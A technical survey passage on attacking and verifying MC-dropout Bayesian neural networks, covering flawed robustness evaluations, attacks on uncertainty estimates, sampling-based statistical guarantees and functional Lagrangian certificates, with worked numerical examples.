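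The random draws should also be fresh each time. Another defence resized and padded images at random, and its designers had attacked it using a small fixed set of random patterns. Accuracy stayed at 32.8% because the attack was fitted only to those patterns. When Athalye and colleagues drew patterns from the whole distribution, accuracy fell to zero.

A subtler mistake is to average the wrong quantity. Let $p_m$ be the probability that the sampled network with mask $m$ gives the correct class. The usual loss is $-\log p$, and since this function is convex,

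$$-\log\mathbb E_m[p_m]\;\le\;\mathbb E_m[-\log p_m].$$

The left side is the loss of the average prediction, which matters for decision robustness. The right side is the average loss, which an attacker can raise without changing the decision. Suppose there are two classes and four equally likely masks, all with $p_m=0.9$. Lowering one $p_m$ to $10^{-10}$ raises the average loss from 0.1 to 5.8, but the mean probability only falls to 0.675, so the decision is still right. Lowering all four to 0.4 makes the decision wrong but raises the average loss only to 0.9. An attacker maximizing the average loss would choose the first change.

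Feng and colleagues found this error and others in published evidence that Bayesian networks resist attack. Earlier work had reported 97% accuracy under attack for one network, trained on MNIST with a slow sampling method that comes close to exact Bayesian inference. The earlier code averaged gradients instead of predictions, applied softmax twice, and had numerical overflow that turned many gradients into zeros. With these errors corrected, accuracy under attack was 2.2%.

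They then ran their own tests on four kinds of Bayesian network, including MC dropout. Their attacks took 40 steps with ten random draws per step, and each prediction averaged 100 draws. These are the results for MC dropout, in per cent:

| Test | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unaltered images | 99.4 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.5 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| The same for an ordinary network | 1.1 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
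| Selective accuracy, half the images with random noise | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| Selective accuracy, half the images attacked | 24.6 | 31.9 | 22.9 |
| Selective accuracy, half the images OOD | 83.9 | 77.1 | 77.5 |
| The same, with the OOD images attacked | 20.0 | 21.4 | 15.3 |

MC dropout gave no more protection against the attack than an ordinary network. Random noise did almost no harm, even though its standard deviation equaled the largest change the attacker could make to a pixel. A network can therefore pass a test on thousands of noisy images and still fail at a nearby point.

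The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Feng and colleagues note that guarantees have been proved only for much smaller changes, so these failures don't contradict them. The failures do show that random weights alone don't make a network robust. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025) reports a similar failure in a Bayesian network that detects generated faces. After an attack, its accuracy was between 0 and 3.1% on five sets of fakes.

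### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

Even if an attacker can change the predicted class, high uncertainty might reveal the attack. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) reported that dropout networks were significantly more robust than ordinary ones and that their uncertainty separated attacked images from normal ones. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, reasoned that epistemic uncertainty should be high on adversarial inputs if those inputs lie far from the training data.

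There was already evidence against relying on this. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested a detector that flags an input when its outputs vary too much between dropout passes. It caught 96% of the altered digits from two early attacks, with under 1% false alarms, and 75% of those from a stronger attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector. When they first attacked the detector directly, it still caught 60%. They then built inputs designed to work with any random dropout mask, and these fooled the detector 98% of the time. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues later noted in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) that the attack had needed notably large changes to the images.

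Feng and colleagues checked Smith and Gal's code, which used MC dropout on photographs of cats and dogs, and found the leaked batch statistics, badly cropped noisy images and a doubled softmax. After they corrected these errors, the uncertainty detected attacked images no better than chance. In their own tests, even an attack aimed only at accuracy made detection worse than chance (see table), because the network became more certain about the attacked images than about the originals.

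Ledda and colleagues attacked the network's uncertainty estimate instead of its prediction. A doctor might use a network's uncertainty to decide which tumour outlines to check, so an attacker could do harm by making a bad outline look reliable. Their most effective attack pushes all the passes towards the class that the network already favours. They tested it on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with dropout after every convolutional and linear layer, using 150 attack steps and 30 dropout masks per step. Accuracy didn't fall, so an accuracy test would have missed the attack. With a permitted change of 8/255, the variance between passes fell to around $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout and $10^{-6}$ for ensembles of five separately trained networks. They also mixed 600 familiar images with 900 from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other classes. As the permitted change to the unfamiliar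 images grew, the methods began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

MC dropout held up best of the methods compared, but part of that advantage may come from the attack. An attacker can compute the exact gradient for an ensemble of five networks but has to estimate it from 30 masks for MC dropout, so a stronger attack might narrow the difference.

It is less clear whether uncertainty rises or falls under attack. In the ordnance study, Lekhak and colleagues attacked one image of a grenade. The network misclassified it and its uncertainty rose from 0.222 to as much as 5.614, which they took as a sign that MC dropout can flag attacks. They caution that other attacks may not show the same trend. They describe the measure as a variance between passes, but the variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so the figures are presumably for raw scores. Raw scores can vary a great deal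 while the softmax output for the predicted class stays close to 1 on every pass. A system that reads the softmax outputs would then report the wrong class with high confidence.

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found the opposite trend in CLIP, a model that matches images with text and doesn't use MC dropout for its uncertainty. Three strong attacks lowered both accuracy and uncertainty on most of 16 datasets. Ledda and colleagues offer an explanation that could account for both results. When an attack pushes an input across a decision boundary, the passes' predictions diverge at first and uncertainty rises. If the attack continues, the predictions converge on the wrong class and uncertainty falls. Checking for high uncertainty could therefore catch a weak or short attack but miss a stronger one.

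Attackers may also want to raise uncertainty, for instance to flood a human reviewer with false alarms. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked a small Bayesian network that classifies digits without using dropout. They raised its uncertainty on digits and lowered it on images of letters, nearly erasing the difference between the two. Raising uncertainty was easier than lowering it. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports that overconfidence is easier to induce than underconfidence in ordinary networks. The two findings may be compatible because overconfidence there means confidence that exceeds accuracy, so an attack that makes a prediction wrong creates overconfidence even if the confidence doesn't change.

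Some recent evaluations include attacks on uncertainty from the start. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tests its Bayesian networks against an attack that raises uncertainty. It also tests them against Feng and colleagues' two-stage attack, which first makes the prediction wrong and then makes the network more certain of that wrong prediction. For MC dropout, a fair test of an OOD specification would search for the unfamiliar input with the highest mean confidence.

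### What an attack and a certificate can each settle

Let $m^*$ be the lowest mean probability of the correct class anywhere in the region. An attack produces a particular input $\hat x$, and the mean probability there can't be below the minimum. A certificate produces a proved lower bound $L$. Together they bracket the truth:

$$L\;\le\;m^*\;\le\;\bar p_y(\hat x).$$

In the two-unit example, $m^*$ is 0.611. An attacker who starts at $x=0$ stays there, because the slope of the mean probability is exactly zero at that point, and reports 0.671. An attacker who starts anywhere else reaches one of the ends and finds 0.611. The lower bound from Wicker and colleagues that uses the confidence of the correct networks is $L=0.24$.

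Suppose the specification requires a mean probability of at least 0.65. This is false, and the attack that reaches an end finds a violation, but the attack that stalls at zero does not. If the specification requires at least 0.5, it is true, so neither attack can find a violation. Their failure doesn't prove the specification, and the certificate of 0.24 is too weak to prove it. If the specification requires at least 0.2, the certificate proves it, and there is no reason to run more attacks.

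Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack defeats a defence, so the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. With MC dropout, even an apparently successful attack needs checking, because the tester usually estimates the mean probability at $\hat x$ from a sample of masks. The tester should draw new masks for this estimate, since the attack may be overfitted to the old ones. With 100 masks the standard error can be as large as 0.05, so a measured 0.47 doesn't refute a requirement that the mean be at least 0.5. With 10,000 masks the standard error is at most 0.005, and the same measurement would be convincing evidence of a violation.

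A failed certificate is as inconclusive as a failed attack. Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of their guarantees depends heavily on the method used to bound the values inside the network, so a proof can fail on a robust network because those bounds are loose. Across a test set, the share of inputs with a certificate is a lower limit on the share that are robust, and the share that no attack has broken is an upper limit. Inputs with no certificate and no successful attack remain undecided until someone finds a tighter bound or a better attack.

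## How much can be guaranteed by sampling masks and verifying each sampled network?

A sampled network is an ordinary network, so an ordinary verifier can check whether it behaves correctly on a whole input region. Repeating the check for a few hundred random masks gives an estimate of per-network robustness, $P_{\text{net}}$, the probability that a sampled network is correct everywhere in the region. The number of masks required doesn't depend on how many exist, so it is the same for the two-unit example, which has four, as for the telescope classifier, which has $2^{512}$.

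### The procedure

Cardelli and colleagues developed this method for any Bayesian neural network whose weights one can sample. With MC dropout, each round has three steps:

1. Draw a mask from the dropout distribution.
2. Run a deterministic verifier on the sampled network, over the whole input region.
3. Record 1 if the region contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't.

After $n$ rounds, the average of the records, $\hat p$, estimates the probability $p$ that a violating input exists for a random mask. Robustness is $1-p$. In Problem 1, a violation is a change of more than $\delta$ in the softmax output, but the same procedure works for correctness or any other property the verifier can decide.

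In the two-unit example, only the mask that keeps both units gives a network that is correct on the whole region. Out of 292 random masks, about 73 will pass verification, so the estimate of $P_{\text{net}}$ will be close to the true value of 1/4.

The verifier covers every input in the region but only a sample of the masks. This is sensible because an attacker chooses the input but not the mask, which is drawn at random.

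### How many masks are enough

The tester chooses an error margin $\theta$ and a small probability $\gamma$ of exceeding it, and wants

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|>\theta\big)\le\gamma.$$

Let $Z$ be a single record, 0 or 1. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative random quantity reaches $c$ with probability at most its mean divided by $c$. Applying it to $e^{sn(\hat p-p)}$ for any $s>0$ gives

$$\Pr(\hat p-p\ge\theta)\;\le\;e^{-sn\theta}\,\big(\mathbb E[e^{s(Z-p)}]\big)^n\;\le\;e^{-sn\theta+ns^2/8}.$$

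The last step uses Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds the mean of $e^{s(Z-p)}$ by $e^{s^2/8}$ when $Z$ lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is smallest at $s=4\theta$, where it equals $e^{-2n\theta^2}$. Underestimates obey the same bound, so the total probability of a bad estimate is at most $2e^{-2n\theta^2}$. This is no more than $\gamma$ when

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2\theta^2}.$$

Cardelli and colleagues call this the Chernoff bound. They set $\theta=\gamma=0.075$, which gives $3.283/0.01125=291.9$, or 292 masks.

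The Chernoff bound has to hold for every $p$, including one half, where yes-or-no records vary most. They vary much less when $p$ is near 0 or 1. A bound that the mathematician Pascal Massart published in 1990 takes advantage of this, but it depends on $p$, which is what the tester is trying to find out. Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2018), in *On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking*, get round this by using a confidence interval $[a,b]$ for $p$. They spend part of the allowed error probability, $\alpha$, on the chance that the interval misses $p$, and use the worst value inside the interval. If $b<1/2$, the requirement becomes

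$$n>\frac{2}{9\theta^2}\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{2}{\gamma-\alpha}\Big)\,(3b+\theta)\big(3(1-b)-\theta\big).$$

After each mask, the algorithm updates the interval and the required $n$, and stops once it has enough samples. It never uses more than the Chernoff number. With $\alpha=0.05$, Cardelli and colleagues' method needs at most 171 masks when the upper limit $b$ is 0.1 or less, and at most 181 when the lower limit $a$ is 0.9 or more. The two figures should be equal, because estimating $p$ is equivalent to estimating $1-p$. They differ because the published formula for $a>1/2$ has a plus sign where symmetry requires a minus, which makes the required $n$ slightly larger than necessary. When the relevant limit is between about 0.23 and 0.79, the Chernoff bound needs fewer masks.

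A run with no violations stops even sooner, after 94 masks with Clopper–Pearson intervals. These intervals are computed directly from the binomial distribution and contain the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level.

In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) warn that recomputing a confidence interval after every sample and stopping once it is narrow enough is not sound in general. The stopping time depends on the same random results as the estimate, so a run can stop too soon by chance. They count the Massart approach as sound, but describe it as a two-step method in which a rough interval determines the size of the final sample. Jegourel and colleagues' printed algorithm, which Cardelli and colleagues adopt, instead rechecks its stopping condition after every sample.

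The practical risk looks small. Jegourel and colleagues ran their algorithm 200 times for each of seven values of $p$, using Clopper–Pearson intervals, a margin of 0.01 and a target success rate of 95%. For every value, at least 99% of the estimates were within the margin. With a cruder interval based on the normal distribution, that share fell to 92.5% in one case. A tester who wants a strict guarantee can fix the number of masks in advance. Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson intervals for this too, which require only about 150 masks for $\theta=\gamma=0.075$.

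### The cost of ruling out rare failures

A margin of 0.075 is too coarse for a safety claim. If none of the masks produces a violation, the estimate is zero, but the guarantee still allows a failure probability of 7.5%. Reducing the margin is expensive because $n$ grows with $1/\theta^2$, while reducing $\gamma$ is cheap because it appears only inside a logarithm:

| Aim | Chance of error | Masks |
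|---|---|---|
| Estimate $p$ to within 0.075 | 0.075 | 292 |
| Estimate $p$ to within 0.075 | one in a billion | 1,904 |
| Estimate $p$ to within 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 |
| Estimate $p$ to within 0.001 | 0.05 | 1.84 million |
| Show that $p<0.001$, if no mask fails | 0.05 | 2,995 |

All but the last row use the Chernoff bound. The last row uses the rule for clean trials from the discussion of testing, which needs far fewer masks because it only checks whether $p$ is below a limit. This rule requires every sampled mask to pass. If a single mask fails, the tester needs about 4,700 masks to reach the same conclusion, and must have planned for that before starting. Drawing more masks only because one in the first batch failed brings back the problem of stopping rules.

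An absolute margin can also be too coarse for a small probability, since an estimate of 0.001 with a margin of 0.01 could be off by a factor of ten. Jegourel and colleagues therefore also ran a version with a relative margin. To estimate $p$ to within 10% of its value with 99% confidence, their algorithm used an average of 10,484 samples for $p=0.1$, 112,880 for $p=0.01$ and 1,135,687 for $p=0.001$. For a dropout network, each sample requires solving a full verification problem.

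### Experiments on digits and traffic signs

Cardelli and colleagues compared MC dropout with two other ways of getting a distribution over weights, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Their version of variational inference fits a normal distribution to the weights. HMC draws weights by simulating a moving particle, without assuming a shape for the posterior. Its samples approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough.

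Only the smallest experiment used a complete verification step. Its network had 512 hidden units and distinguished handwritten ones from sevens. The verifier, a reachability method from 2018, computes the range of the network's output over a region of inputs, along with the inputs that produce the extremes. It was too slow for whole images, so the experiment let only a small marked patch of pixels vary in two test images. The results therefore cover every change to that patch within the allowed range, but no changes elsewhere.

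Robustness changed gradually with the size of the region and the tolerance $\delta$ for HMC and variational inference, but jumped between 0 and 1 for MC dropout. Let $D(m)$ be the largest change in the softmax output that any input in the region can cause under mask $m$. Robustness at tolerance $\delta$ is the share of masks with $D(m)\le\delta$. A jump from 0 to 1 as $\delta$ increases means that $D(m)$ is almost the same for every mask, so nearly all the sampled networks are about equally vulnerable to an attacker.

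Cardelli and colleagues suggest that MC dropout may underestimate uncertainty under attack. That is plausible, since the three methods had similar accuracy and HMC is the closest of them to exact Bayesian inference. But two images are little evidence, and a simpler possible explanation is that each score sums over hundreds of units, which dropout removes independently, so much of the randomness may average out. The result may also depend on the dropout rate of 0.5, which they chose because it gave the highest test accuracy. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that uncertainty estimates from MC dropout are sensitive to the rate and to the network's architecture.

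For the full MNIST dataset and for photographs of two kinds of traffic sign, they replaced the verifier with gradient attacks, fitting a separate attack to each sampled network. They also switched to the variant of the property in which the label is drawn at random from the softmax probabilities. On 50 MNIST images, the robustness values for MC dropout again clustered near 0 and 1, while those for HMC were more often in between. MC dropout did well against weak attacks but lost its advantage as the attacks got stronger. The comparison isn't entirely fair to MC dropout, because the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST was only about 87%, according to the preprint.

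The traffic-sign network had one convolutional layer with 25 filters, a layer of 256 units, and about 4.3 million weights. In the published version, Cardelli and colleagues report that its robustness under strong attacks fell to zero with variational inference but not with HMC or MC dropout. They attribute this to drawing labels at random from the predicted probabilities. If an attack leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.4, a random draw still picks that class 40% of the time. Variational inference was overconfident, so random draws picked the correct class less often. A system that always reports the most probable class wouldn't benefit from random draws, so this result isn't evidence that MC dropout would protect it.

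Estimating robustness took an average of 120 seconds per image. If each image needed between 94 and 292 masks, each sampled network took roughly 0.4 to 1.3 seconds. At the same speed, 2,995 masks would take between 20 minutes and a little over an hour, and 1.84 million would take between 9 and 27 days. A complete verifier working on whole images could be far slower.

### When the verifier can't decide

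If an attack replaces the verifier, a mask passes whenever the attack finds no violation, even if one exists. The statistical guarantee then covers only the probability that this attack fails, which may be much higher than $P_{\text{net}}$. But the violations the attack finds are real, so the estimate is still a valid upper bound on $P_{\text{net}}$, up to sampling error.

Bound propagation instead gives a lower bound, which remains valid when every "unknown" is counted as a failure because the method is sound. Suppose that, out of 292 sampled networks, bound propagation proves 200 correct, an attack breaks 60, and 32 remain undecided. The proved share is 0.685, and the share not broken by the attack is 0.795. Subtracting the margin of 0.075 from the proved share and adding it to the unbroken share puts $P_{\text{net}}$ between 0.61 and 0.87. The total chance of error is still at most 0.075,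 because each bound can fail in only one direction.

Sampling can also give a guarantee about the mean prediction. Wicker includes a statistical estimator for decision robustness in his thesis. One simple approach starts from the lowest probability that each sampled network gives the correct class anywhere in the region. With $p_y(x';m)$ for the probability of class $y$ at input $x'$ under mask $m$,

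$$\min_{x'\in R}\mathbb E_m\big[p_y(x';m)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_m\Big[\min_{x'\in R}p_y(x';m)\Big].$$

The attacker has to choose one input for all the masks on the left side, but can choose a new input for each mask on the right, which can only lower the result. The minima lie between 0 and 1, so the Chernoff calculation applies to their average unchanged. If a minimum is too hard to compute exactly, a bound-propagation verifier can give a lower bound on it.

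In the two-unit example, three masks have a minimum of 0.27 and one has 0.95, so the average is 0.44. This is better than the earlier bound of 0.24, but the true minimum of the mean is 0.61. Since 0.44 is below one half, this approach can't prove decision robustness here, however many masks the tester draws. The bound is loose because it lets the attacker choose a separate input for each mask, not because the masks are sampled.

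### Driving a simulated car

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues applied the same statistics to a car in the driving simulator CARLA. A single network computed the steering angle from a camera image. For MC dropout, they applied dropout to three layers near the output and learned the dropout rates (0.1, 0.08 and 0.08) during training.

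Their safety property is the probability that the car stays inside a safe set of positions at every step of a drive, up to a fixed time. Each sample is one simulated drive, which counts as a success if the car never leaves the safe set. The method uses no verifier, so it doesn't check every input in a region. The guarantee covers drives that resemble the simulated ones, and the simulations can easily miss a rare camera image that would cause a crash.

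On a roundabout, MC dropout had a perfect score in the clear weather of its training data, while HMC and variational inference did not. Its estimated safety was 0.87 across several kinds of weather without rain, and fell to 0.58 when rain was included. Over all weathers, the estimates were 0.766 for HMC and 0.91 for variational inference. Michelmore and colleagues give a margin of 0.05 for these estimates but no number of drives or confidence level. For that margin, the Chernoff bound requires 738 drives at 95% confidence.

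The fall from 0.87 to 0.58 shows how much such a number depends on the choice of scenarios. A drop of exactly this size would occur if a third of the drives took place in rain and all of those failed. With fewer rainy drives, the same controller would have looked much safer, and the statistical guarantee would have been just as valid.

Another measure, real-time decision confidence, uses sampled masks. It is the probability that a randomly sampled network steers within a set distance of the angle the system has chosen. When this probability fell below 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted the operator. Below 0.6, the car braked and signaled the operator to take over. The car also slowed down when mutual information was high, which happens when individual passes are confident but their predictions differ. With these rules, safety in front of an unfamiliar obstacle rose from 0.00 to 0.90, but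 that result was for variational inference.

Precise estimates of decision confidence are hard to get in real time. In a forerunner of this study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) ran 128 dropout passes per image on a desktop computer and processed about six images per second. By the Chernoff bound, 128 passes determine a probability only to within 0.12 at 95% confidence, a margin wider than the gap between the two thresholds. A margin of 0.05 at the same confidence would require 738 passes per image. Even then, up to 5% of estimates could fall outside the margin on average, which is 18 per minute at six images per second.

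Recent work uses parts of this approach in other settings. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) includes the uncertainty from MC dropout in a probabilistic model of a system's safety, as one factor alongside the completeness of the data. *BaB-prob* (2025) keeps the network fixed and adds random Gaussian noise to the input. It splits the problem by branch and bound, estimates the probabilities by sampling, and attaches a statistical confidence level to the final decision. Its guarantee covers the share of noisy inputs on which the network behaves correctly, whereas the guarantee from Cardelli and colleagues covers the worst input for each sampled network.

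### Is a confidence bound good enough?

Berrada and colleagues consider a verification certificate valid only if the final computation gives the exact value or a guaranteed upper bound. A sampled estimate can't meet that standard, since there is always some chance that the masks were unrepresentative. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing the results of Cardelli and Michelmore as statistical confidence bounds and later results for Bayesian networks as certified guarantees.

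The distinction matters less than it seems for per-network robustness. The tester chooses the error probability in advance, and 1,904 masks are enough to make it one in a billion at a margin of 0.075. A certificate that $P_{\text{net}}\ge0.99$ would allow one sampled network in a hundred to fail. A one-in-a-billion chance that the figure is wrong is negligible by comparison, though the coarse margin is a more serious weakness.

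Sampling also works for unit dropout, weight dropout and the spatial dropout of the telescope classifier, because it requires only independent draws of the whole mask and a verifier for ordinary networks. Units within a mask can depend on each other. Wicker and colleagues say the main limitation of their later method, which gives certified bounds, is the need to bound and divide up the space of weights, a step that sampling avoids.

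With an error probability of $\gamma=0.075$ per image, a tester who checks 10,000 images could get up to 750 estimates outside the margin on average. To have 95% confidence that all 10,000 are within it, the tester can divide a total error probability of 0.05 equally among the images, which increases the number of masks needed per image from 292 to 1,147.

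## Can the average over all masks be bounded with certainty?

In the two-unit example, verifying sampled networks one at a time gave a lower bound of 0.44 on the mean probability, too low to prove decision robustness. Berrada and colleagues bound the mean prediction over all masks, for every input in the region, without sampling. Their method, the functional Lagrangian, splits the network into layers and solves one small maximisation problem for each.

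### From one layer to the next

When an input $x_0$ enters an MC-dropout network, the values at later layers become random. Let $X_k$ be the vector of values at layer $k$, with $X_K$ the class scores, and let $p_k$ be the distribution of $X_k$. If $\pi_k(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the next layer's values are $y$ when this layer's are $x$, then

$$p_{k+1}(y)=\int \pi_k(y\mid x)\,p_k(x)\,dx.$$

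For a dropout layer, the integral is a sum over masks. The formula assumes that the masks of different layers are independent, as they are in ordinary MC dropout.

The specification concerns an average $\mathbb E[c(X_K)]$, where $c$ is a function of the scores. For decision robustness, $c$ is the softmax probability of a wrong class minus that of the correct class. For OOD inputs, it is the probability of one class minus the confidence threshold. The property holds if the largest value of this average over the input region, written OPT, is at most zero.

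Finding OPT exactly means searching over inputs while keeping track of every distribution $p_k$, and a single layer with 128 dropout units has $2^{128}$ masks. Lagrangian duality, a standard way to simplify such problems, replaces a constraint with a penalty in the objective for violating it. The penalty per unit of violation is called a multiplier. The constraint above has to hold for every possible vector $y$, so it needs a multiplier for each $y$. These multipliers form a function, $\lambda_{k+1}(y)$, which gives the method its name.

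With the constraints gone, the objective is a sum of terms that each involve only one of the distributions, so each can be maximised separately. The term for a middle layer is an average under $p_k$. An average can't exceed its largest value, so the worst distribution puts all its probability on one vector, and a search over vectors replaces the search over distributions. This gives the dual bound

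$$g(\lambda)=\max_{x_0\in R}\mathbb E\big[\lambda_1(X_1)\mid x_0\big]+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\max_{x\in\mathcal X_k}\Big(\mathbb E\big[\lambda_{k+1}(X_{k+1})\mid X_k=x\big]-\lambda_k(x)\Big)+\max_{y\in\mathcal X_K}\big(c(y)-\lambda_K(y)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal X_k$ is a box that contains the values at layer $k$ for every input in the region and every mask. Bound propagation computes these boxes before the dual calculation starts.

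### Why any multipliers give a valid bound

The main theorem has two parts. First, $g(\lambda)\ge\mathrm{OPT}$ for every choice of multiplier functions. To see why, take any input in the region and write

$$\mathbb E[c(X_K)]=\mathbb E[\lambda_1(X_1)]+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\mathbb E\big[\lambda_{k+1}(X_{k+1})-\lambda_k(X_k)\big]+\mathbb E\big[c(X_K)-\lambda_K(X_K)\big].$$

Every $\lambda$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and the equation is true for any values of $\lambda$. Each term on the right is at most the matching maximum in $g(\lambda)$, so the sum of the maxima is at least $\mathbb E[c(X_K)]$ for every input, including the worst.

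Second, the best multipliers make the bound exact. They are $\lambda_K^*=c$ for the last layer and $\lambda_k^*(x)=\mathbb E[\lambda_{k+1}^*(X_{k+1})\mid X_k=x]$ for each earlier layer. Every maximum after the first is then zero, and the first is the largest value of $\mathbb E[c(X_K)]$ over the region, which is OPT.

This second part has limited practical use, because computing the first maximum with the best multipliers means solving the original problem. Neural network verification is NP-hard even without randomness, so nobody expects a fast general solution. In practice the multipliers have to come from a simple family, such as linear functions, for which each maximisation is easy. The bound is then looser because each term is maximised separately. The vector that maximises one layer's term may be one that the previous layer never produces, and simple multipliers can't fully penalise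 the mismatch.

Berrada and colleagues look for good multipliers by gradient descent:

1. Start with some parameters $\theta$ for the multiplier functions.
2. Solve the maximisation for each layer, approximately if necessary.
3. Change $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the sum of the maxima.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop and compute $g$ for the final $\theta$, either exactly or with a guaranteed upper bound.

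Any $\theta$ gives a valid bound, so the search doesn't have to find the best one. But an approximate maximisation can underestimate $g$, so only the last step can produce a certificate. The settings that DeepMind released for the dropout experiments therefore use the final multipliers instead of those with the lowest value recorded during the search.

The bound is valid only if the averages are also correct, and a small example in the paper uses an incorrect one. The example bounds the mean of $e^{-X}$ from above, where $X$ follows a normal distribution with centre 1 and variance 1, truncated to the interval from 0 to 1. Ignoring the distribution gives a bound of 1. The paper uses a linear multiplier, takes the mean of $X$ to be 1, and reports a bound of about 0.37. But $X$ could have a mean of 1 only if it always equalled 1. Its mean is actually 0.540, which gives a bound of 0.659. The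 exact answer is $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.607, so the reported bound is too low. The error doesn't affect the theorem or the experiments.

### Linear multipliers and dropout

For all the dropout experiments, the multipliers are linear: $\lambda_k(x)=\theta_k\cdot x$. Suppose the next layer computes $W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+b$ with random weights $W$. The average in a middle layer's term is then

$$\mathbb E\big[\theta_{k+1}\cdot(W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+b)\big]=\theta_{k+1}\cdot\big(\mathbb E[W]\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathbb E[b]\big),$$

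so only the mean weights matter. Write $a=\mathbb E[W]^{\top}\theta_{k+1}$. The term splits into one problem per unit, which is to maximise $a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\theta_{k,i}\,z$ for $z$ between $l_i$ and $u_i$. This function is made of two straight pieces that meet at zero, so its maximum is at $l_i$, at $u_i$, or at zero if zero lies between them. Checking three numbers per unit solves the layer exactly.

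When the surviving outputs are divided by the keep probability, the mean weights equal the trained weights. The calculation up to the final scores is therefore the same as for the network without dropout. The masks affect it only through the boxes $\mathcal X_k$, which must cover every mask.

A certificate that uses linear multipliers and separate ranges for each score is valid for both weight dropout and unit dropout. The paper's appendix assumes weight dropout, but unit dropout gives the same mean weights. It also gives the same range for each score taken by itself, since one score uses each incoming unit only once.

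### The softmax step

The last maximisation is harder because it contains the softmax. For the confidence in class $k$, the problem is to maximise

$$\mathrm{softmax}(y)_k-\theta_K\cdot y$$

over a box of scores. This function can have several local maxima, and a certificate needs the highest.

At the highest point, each score is at its lower limit, at its upper limit, or somewhere in between. With $d$ classes that makes $3^d$ combinations. For each one, the algorithm fixes the scores that are at a limit and looks for points where the slope in every remaining direction is zero. If all the scores are free and $p$ is the softmax output, these conditions are

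$$p_k(1-p_k)=\theta_{K,k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad -p_k\,p_j=\theta_{K,j}\ \text{ for }j\ne k.$$

The first equation is quadratic in $p_k$, and substituting its solution into the second gives the other probabilities. Scores at a limit add constants to the equations, which can still be solved. The algorithm keeps the best point that lies inside the box.

Ten classes give 59,049 combinations, which Berrada and colleagues say a cluster of processors can work through in milliseconds. The count depends only on the number of classes, so a deeper or wider network doesn't make this step slower. A hundred classes would give about $5\times10^{47}$ combinations, far too many to search exhaustively.

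The general formula in the appendix has an error, so anyone reimplementing this step should derive the equations again. The printed factor $\mu_i(1-r)$ should be $\mu_i-r$, where $\mu_i$ is the weight on class $i$'s probability and $r$ is a ratio that comes from the fixed scores. For the confidence in a single class, the two factors agree when that class's score is free but not when it is at a limit. Code that uses the printed factor could miss the true maximum and issue an invalid certificate.

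### The two-unit example again

In the two-unit network, the values before the ReLUs are $h_1=1+x$ and $h_2=1-x$, and the score is $s=-1+2m_1\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)+2m_2\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$. Let $c(s)=\sigma(-s)$ be the probability of the wrong class. Take the linear multipliers $\lambda_2(s)=-\theta s$ for the score and $\lambda_1(h)=-\theta(h_1+h_2)$ for the hidden layer.

The input term is $-\theta(1+x+1-x)=-2\theta$ at every input. In the middle term, the mean score is $-1+h_1+h_2$, so everything cancels except $\theta$. Adding the last term gives

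$$g=\max_{s\in[l,u]}\big(\sigma(-s)+\theta s\big)-\theta,$$

and the mean probability of the correct class is at least $1-g$.

The result depends on the range of scores $[l,u]$. The true range is $[-1,3]$, but plain interval arithmetic gives $[-1,7]$. It allows both hidden units to output 2 at the same input, even though their outputs always add up to 2. Dividing by the keep probability then doubles each 2 to 4.

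| $\theta$ | Lower bound with range $[-1,7]$ | Lower bound with range $[-1,3]$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 0.091 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 0.15 | 0.099 | 0.569 |
| 0.171 | below 0 | 0.611 |

With $\theta=0$, the calculation uses only the range, and the bound is the probability at the lowest possible score, which is what bound propagation alone gives. The worst score at $\theta=0$ is $-1$ and the mean score is 1, so raising $\theta$ by a small amount lowers $g$ by twice that amount. With the loose range, raising $\theta$ improves the bound until $\theta$ reaches about 0.091. The worst score then jumps to 7, and raising $\theta$ further makes the bound worse.

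The best bound with the loose range is 0.451, which is below one half, so the proof fails. With the true range it is 0.611, and the proof succeeds. That bound happens to equal the exact minimum because at the two worst inputs, $x=-1$ and $x=1$, half the masks give a score of $-1$ and half give 3. These scores are the two ends of the range and also maximise the last term. The proof doesn't need the exact range, since an upper limit of 5 would still give 0.510.

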